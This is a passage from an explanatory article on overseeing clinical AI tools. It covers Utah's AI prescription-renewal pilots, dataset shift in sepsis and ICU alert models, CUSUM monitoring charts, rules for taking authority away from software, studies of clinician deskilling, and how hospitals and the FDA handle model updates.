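Utah can suspend its own rules but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot raises several questions under federal law. One is whether the app is a medical device and, if so, whether it needs the FDA's permission and got it before the pilot began. Another is whether software can prescribe at all, or only a licensed human can.

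The FDA's guidance on decision-support software makes the first question hard to avoid, because it treats software that advises patients directly as a medical device. The office holds that its agreements concern only state law and don't interfere with the FDA's authority. The FDA appears content to wait. It declined to comment in January, and in July the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that it had signalled no plan to intervene. Until that changes, patients depend mainly on the state's safeguards.

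### The case for access

The state's main argument for the pilots is that many people struggle to get a prescription at all. It estimates that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate mental health care. A new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment, while software can process a request in minutes. The software is also cheap. Doctronic charged $4 a renewal at launch, and Nolla's app costs about $5 a month, compared with $150 to $300 for a typical visit to a dermatologist.

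Both Doctronic and the office cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. Easier renewals could prevent only some of those deaths. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting a prescription, a figure that includes people who can't afford the drug. Others stop because of side effects, forget, or doubt they need the treatment.

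Even while doctors must approve every request, patients can submit one at night and avoid an appointment, though they may wait for approval. The case for promotion depends on how much more patients would benefit from lighter review, which the office doesn't yet know. After three months, it said it had no robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later stages. Doctronic's agreement lists the time from request to pharmacy as a benchmark only for the third stage. Measuring it from the start would show how long patients wait for the doctor, the delay that promotion would remove.

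### Current status and the return to full review

No pilot is known to have left its first stage. Fierce Healthcare found Doctronic still in that stage seven months after it began. Nolla started on 5 October 2026, and August AI had not begun by 8 October. Doctronic's 12 months ended in late October. On 24 October, the office's FAQ still described any continuation as the office's decision and announced no extension. If the office doesn't grant one, the suspended rules apply again and the software loses its authority to renew prescriptions.

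The slow pace is reassuring in one respect, since the state has not treated the 12-month term as a timetable for advancing the pilot. According to the FAQ, a pilot that misses a benchmark cannot advance.

The office also sets out a rule for taking authority away from the software in pilots that start treatment, such as Nolla's. The company must report any critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event within 24 hours. The report immediately pauses the software's independent prescribing, and doctors go back to reviewing every case. Doctronic's agreement has no such automatic step. If Doctronic breaks its obligations, the office can demand a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement becomes void if the plan is inadequate. The office can also end the agreement at will.

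The automatic rule works well for sudden, obvious harm because nobody has to debate whether to act while patients are at risk. But it depends on someone noticing the harm and linking it to the software. The triggers don't include a gradual fall in agreement with doctors or a rise in missed hard stops that happen to hurt nobody.

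## After promotion: monitoring, demotion and new versions

A tool's performance can also fall slowly, without any event that someone would report. The results that justified its promotion came from particular patients, equipment and clinical practices, and they predict its performance less well as these change. A hospital therefore has to decide before promoting a tool which results would lead it to reverse the promotion, and keep measuring the tool's performance afterwards.

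### Why the evidence expires

Dataset shift is a mismatch between the data a model learned from and the data it now receives. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) groups its causes into changes in technology, population and behaviour. A laboratory may adopt a more sensitive test for heart damage, so a detectable result no longer means what it did. A city hospital may take over rural clinics, whose patients differ from its own. A change in payment may lead doctors to record sepsis more often, even though no more patients have it.

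The University of Michigan's hospital switched off Epic's sepsis model in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported too many alerts. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. From three weeks before the first COVID-19 cases to three weeks after, the number of patients in the hospitals fell by 35%, but the number of alerts rose by 43%. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%.

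Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the hospital's AI committee, blame dataset shift, since the pandemic had changed how fever related to bacterial sepsis. But Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker. Switching the model off was still reasonable, because stretched staff were getting far more alerts and the response to them was designed for bacterial sepsis.

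A tool that fails to give needed alerts may draw fewer complaints than one that gives too many. At Penn Medicine, a routine check found that a tool for predicting which patients were likely to die had become 7 percentage points worse at this during the pandemic, according to KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money*. Ravi Parikh, who led the study of the tool, said it had failed hundreds of times to prompt doctors to have conversations that might have spared patients unnecessary chemotherapy.

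*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes MedLog, a standard way to record each use of a model, including its version, inputs, output and, where possible, what happened next. Bern's university hospital used MedLog for 114 days, running into 2026, to monitor BEACON, which warns intensive care staff of circulatory and respiratory failure. Doctors had complained of frequent alarms just after admission. In the log, 16.5% of all alarms came in a patient's first hour, and these early alarms were about as frequent in patients who later deteriorated as in those who did not. The hospital stopped sending doctors the first-hour alarms and kept the rest.

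The log also showed that BEACON gave lower risk scores to patients without a recent lactate test (a blood test that helps to reveal circulatory failure), a fault that nobody at the bedside could have seen. Among patients who went into circulatory failure within eight hours, the average score was 0.18 when the last test was less than two hours old and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The model had partly learned that doctors test the patients they are worried about. Its developers had looked for this effect in old records and found little, because they had excluded periods with missing measurements.

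### When successful alerts look like false alarms

Successful treatment can make correct alerts look wrong, as in a silent trial, and the problem grows once staff act on the alerts. Suppose a ward tool flags 100 of 1,000 patients each month. Without treatment, 40 of the flagged patients and 10 of the others would deteriorate. Staff respond to the alerts and prevent 30 of the 40 cases.

| | Staff ignore the alerts | Staff act on the alerts |
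|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 10 of 900 | 10 of 900 |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |

The software is the same in both columns. A hospital that demoted any tool whose positive predictive value fell below 20% would demote this one because its alerts prevented 30 cases a month. If staff then grew tired of the alerts and ignored them, the measured value would return to 40%.

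Retraining the model on these records would teach it to rate patients like the 30 as low-risk. *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, from the University of Michigan IHPI, describes a Mount Sinai simulation based on 130,000 critical care admissions, in which retraining could help at first and then degrade the model further.

The most direct remedy is to withhold a few alerts at random and track those patients' outcomes. The tool in the example sends 1,200 alerts a year. If the hospital withheld 120 of them (10%), about 48 of those patients would deteriorate, and the estimated positive predictive value would be 40% (95% confidence interval about 31% to 49%). But the alerts would have prevented 36 of those 48 cases. Withholding 2% would reduce the preventable cases to about seven a year but widen the interval to roughly 20% to 60%.

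That is a lot to sacrifice for a measurement, and the usual defence of hiding alerts in a silent trial no longer applies once the hospital has evidence that they help. Withholding alerts is easier to defend when they are just above the threshold, where the benefit is least certain. It is also defensible if the response team can't reach every flagged patient, since choosing at random among patients with similar scores is then fair.

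Statistical adjustment can reduce the number of alerts that need to be withheld, but it can't always replace withholding them. A common method gives more weight to untreated patients who resemble the treated ones. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, point out that this fails when a fixed rule decides who is treated. If every score above 60 sets off an alert, no patient who scores 80 goes without one, so there is no comparison group at that score. Pausing the whole programme would provide one, but the hospital would have to find other work for the response team.

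Chen and colleagues instead use data from a randomised trial. The usual approach measures the model only on the control group, which wastes the data from treated patients. Averaging the AUC from both groups is biased and can favour the worse of two models, because it penalises a model for giving high scores to the patients whom treatment helps most. Their method uses the control group to estimate each patient's risk without treatment, then reweights the treated patients to resemble an untreated group. In tests on synthetic and real data, it identified the better model more often than using the control group alone did. A hospital could therefore withhold fewer alerts and still measure performance as precisely, but it would still have to withhold some.

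A regression discontinuity design compares patients just above and below the alert threshold, so no alerts have to be withheld. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) extends this design to models and thresholds that change during the study. The extended method relies on updates being rare or gradual, and the paper warns that updating too early or too often can mean reacting to random noise.

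Process measures avoid the problem by recording the patient's condition before treatment can change it. For example, a nurse who answers an alert can note whether the patient already looks unwell. Test results are less reliable because alerts can prompt the tests. In Bern, patients had a lactate test within four hours of 74% of circulatory alarms, compared with 60% of similar periods without an alarm. This may be because the patients were getting worse, but if alarms do prompt tests, the results will have verification bias.

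### A chart for missed cases

Suppose the clinic from the earlier example now lets its software issue repeat prescriptions without advance approval. Each week, an expert audits 100 randomly chosen completed renewals for misses, which are renewals that should have gone to a doctor. To pass the gate, the software needed a miss rate below 1 in 200, which would average one miss every two weeks in these audits. The clinic wants to know quickly if the rate rises to 1 in 50, or two misses a week.

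One week's count is too small to judge alone, so the clinic uses a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart:

1. It picks an allowance between the acceptable and unacceptable weekly counts, here 1.
2. Each week it adds the misses found to a running total and subtracts the allowance.
3. If the total falls below zero, it resets the total to zero, so that a long good spell can't hide a later decline.
4. When the total reaches a limit, here 3, it investigates.

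| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses found | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The chart signals in week 8. The last zero, in week 6, also gives a rough idea of when the trouble began.

A higher limit causes fewer false alarms but longer delays. The table gives averages from the binomial distribution, assuming the expert spots every miss. For comparison, the last row shows a simpler control chart, which uses each week's results alone.

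| Signal when | Time between false alarms, at 1 miss in 200 | Weeks to detect 1 in 100 | Weeks to detect 1 in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running total reaches 2 | 46 weeks | 8 | 2.5 |
| Running total reaches 3 | 3.4 years | 15 | 3.5 |
| Running total reaches 4 | 12.5 years | 24 | 4.5 |
| One week's count reaches 4 | 11.5 years | 54 | 7 |

The simpler chart gives about as many false alarms as a CUSUM chart with a limit of 4 but takes more than twice as long to detect a doubling of the miss rate. To choose the limit, the clinic should weigh the burden of an investigation against the harm done before a problem is detected. If the software completes 500 renewals a week and its miss rate doubles, a chart with a limit of 4 detects the change about nine weeks later than one with a limit of 3, after 22 more misses.

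False alarms become more frequent as charts are added. With a limit of 3, a hospital with 20 separate charts for different drugs and patient groups would get a false alarm about every nine weeks. In Bern, Noori and colleagues used a CUSUM chart to track the gap in BEACON's AUC between men and women. It briefly reached 0.231, just over its warning limit of 0.225. They think the cause was the small number of patients in each period. A signal is therefore a reason to investigate, starting with whether the auditors, the patients or the software version have changed.

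Auditing takes expert time, so hospitals also chart measures that don't require a judgment on each patient, such as the share of patients who trigger an alert. Across the 24 hospitals in the COVID-19 study, this share had stayed at 9–10% for eight weeks, then rose to 11% one week after the first cases, 15% after two weeks and 21% after three. Staff watching a weekly chart would probably have questioned the rise before the nurses' complaints led Michigan to act.

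Such charts detect change, which may or may not be harmful. Clalit, an Israeli health organisation, monitors the inputs to a model that predicts hospital admissions. In mid-2023 it noticed a shift in the results of one blood test and traced it to a new testing kit. A simulation showed that after 18 months, the shift would have moved the predicted risk by more than one percentage point for only about 1% of patients. The same change in a more important input could have had a much larger effect.

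### How hospitals monitor in practice

Little is known about which methods for monitoring clinical AI work in practice. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, searched the literature up to November 2023 and found 39 sources that described a specific method. Only nine indicated that anyone had tested or used the method in care. A third of the 39 were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations.

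Most sources proposed familiar measures such as sensitivity, predictive values and the AUC, but few explained why. To calculate these, a hospital must know what was wrong with each patient, which it often learns late or not at all. Most methods designed specifically for clinical AI appeared in only one source each. Three sources covered fairness between patient groups, and one of them had put its method into use. Andersen and colleagues found only one official guideline, which gave little advice on measures or statistics. They expected the evidence to grow quickly, and the Bern log is an example of newer work.

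In Becker's Hospital Review's *AI brings new risk to clinical decision support tools, quality leader warns*, a quality specialist says that most organisations may have no defined owner for monitoring AI, unlike medicines or equipment. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) argues that checks are often manual and sporadic, so patients may come to harm before anyone notices a decline in performance. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) proposes weekly or monthly reviews by senior clinicians and safety teams, with extra reviews after incidents, sudden changes in performance and software updates. The reviews would cover error rates, clusters of overrides, IT complaints and the time staff take to deal with each output.

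### Taking authority away

A demotion should be easier to order than a promotion, because a committee that meets monthly can't act soon enough to protect patients over the next few days. The rules for the renewal software might look like this.

| Trigger | Immediate step | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|
| The software misses a hard stop, or a severe error reaches a patient | Doctors approve every renewal again | Any clinician on duty |
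| The chart of audited misses reaches its limit | Doctors approve renewals in the affected drug group during the investigation | The person responsible for monitoring |
| The model or a data source changes without notice | The software runs silently until a team has tested it | The IT manager on call |
| Nobody has done the audits for a month | Doctors approve every renewal until audits resume | The person responsible for monitoring |

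Utah automatically returns to full review after a severe adverse event, but this covers only the first kind of trigger. The last row matters because a chart stays flat when no new data arrive, which can be mistaken for stable performance.

The corrective step should depend on the fault. If a sepsis tool is missing patients, the ward has to resume routine assessment of unflagged patients, because closer review of the alerts won't help the patients it misses. Switching a tool off entirely can harm the patients it was helping, so a narrow change like Bern's is preferable when the fault is narrow.

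The hospital must then find the patients the fault has already affected. In the CUSUM example, the clinic should start with renewals from week 7 onwards, then check earlier weeks if it finds many errors. At 500 renewals a week, that is about 1,000 prescriptions by the time of the signal. Doctors should therefore recheck the most dangerous drugs first and call patients who need a different dose or a blood test. The clinic can trace these patients only if it has logged which software version handled each one. It should also tell patients about any error that affected their care, even if it did no lasting harm.

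### Whether staff can still do the work

Demoting a system works only if people can take the work back, but they may have moved to other jobs or lost some of their skill through lack of practice. The best-known evidence for this loss of skill comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. For a trial, they switched it on or off according to the date, so the same doctors continued to do some examinations without it.

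Budzyń and colleagues compared only colonoscopies done without AI, from about three months before and three months after AI was introduced. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The comparison is a before-and-after study, although it was done within a randomised trial, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 eligible examinations in the second period, up from 795. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the additional patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for age, sex and reason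 for referral, but they had no data on how long doctors spent looking. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this gap important because inspection time can strongly affect detection. She also notes that the paper leaves unclear whether all of the later patients had been randomly assigned to an examination without AI.

In the second period, doctors who used the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was also below the earlier 28.4%. If doctors had only lost skill, one might expect the software to make up for it, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. Advanced adenomas matter most for cancer, and the number found per examination barely changed.

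A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), found no decline. It followed doctors at one centre for three years, with the software in half of the examination rooms, and analysed 4,712 matched patients. In examinations without AI, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas improved, and the others stayed about the same. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomes the result but notes that the research team included developers of the software. It also says the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that all 19 doctors in that study were experienced.

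Together, the two studies do not settle whether the software erodes skill, but a hospital can measure the effect on its own staff. It could switch the tool off on randomly chosen days, as the Polish centres did, and compare the results with a baseline from before it introduced the tool. Those days would also give staff practice at working unaided. If unaided performance fell below the baseline, the hospital would need to retrain staff before it could rely on demotion as a safeguard.

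### When a new version starts again

How much testing an update needs depends on what it can change. If a new version gives identical output on thousands of stored cases, the hospital can probably install it. A new alert threshold changes the workload, which the hospital can calculate from logged scores. A retrained model, a new data source or a new underlying language model should go back to silent operation and then to advance review. A new task or group of patients requires the whole sequence of stages.

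A new version can catch more cases overall and still miss some that the old version caught. Suppose the old version of a sepsis tool catches 160 of 200 cases and the new one catches 165. The new version may have caught 20 patients the old one missed, but lost 15 the old one caught. If most of those 15 have kidney disease, the new version may be worse for that group. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) simulated updates that gave models more data at two American academic centres. The updates changed how the models ranked patients and led to missed alerts, although the study did not show that anyone would have come to harm. Hospitals should therefore run both versions on the same patients and have a clinician examine the cases that only the old version caught.

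In the United States, the maker of a medical device can get some updates authorised in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Congress added these plans to device law in December 2022. Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without a new submission. The FDA's guidance on plans for AI software, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three parts:

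- A description of each planned change.
- A protocol for developing, testing and releasing the changes, with pass marks.
- An assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the maker will control the risks.

The device must keep its intended use. A plan could cover retraining a sepsis model on newer records, for example, but not turning it into software that orders antibiotics.

A predetermined change control plan lets the maker release specified updates without a new FDA submission, but it doesn't show that an update works at a particular hospital. An update can pass the maker's tests and still double the alerts on a ward that set its alert threshold using the old version's scores. Hospitals should ask for notice of each update and the right to delay it while they test it. Software that falls outside device law needs no such plan, so a contract with the maker may be the hospital's only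 protection.

Language models fit this system badly. A plan requires the maker to describe changes in advance, but a company that builds on another firm's model may not know what that firm will change or when. The company can ask for a fixed version, but the other firm may eventually withdraw it.

Detecting a change is also difficult, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Noori and colleagues logged the answers of a model that extracts facts from patients' records for sepsis quality reports in San Diego. When the system repeated a question about the same patient, pairs of answers agreed 95.4% of the time on average, but only 86.4% on whether there had been an infection. If a clinic replays 100 stored cases after an update and five answers differ, the update may have had no effect. The clinic needs to know how often the old version's answers varied when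 a question was repeated, and whether the differences are harmful.

Some teams use a second language model to judge the first one's answers, and the judge can change too. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends regularly having the judge score a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already labelled. If its scores for the same answers change, the judge has changed. Fixed cases can't show whether the judge is reliable on current patients, so clinicians must also review new cases, including some that the judge rejected.

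Frequent updates limit how much authority a clinic can give a decision-support tool. If the renewal software's model changed every three months, the clinic would finish its 60-working-day test for severe errors just as the next version arrived. The clinic could keep requiring a doctor's approval for the most dangerous drugs, or choose a model whose supplier guarantees a fixed version for several years.
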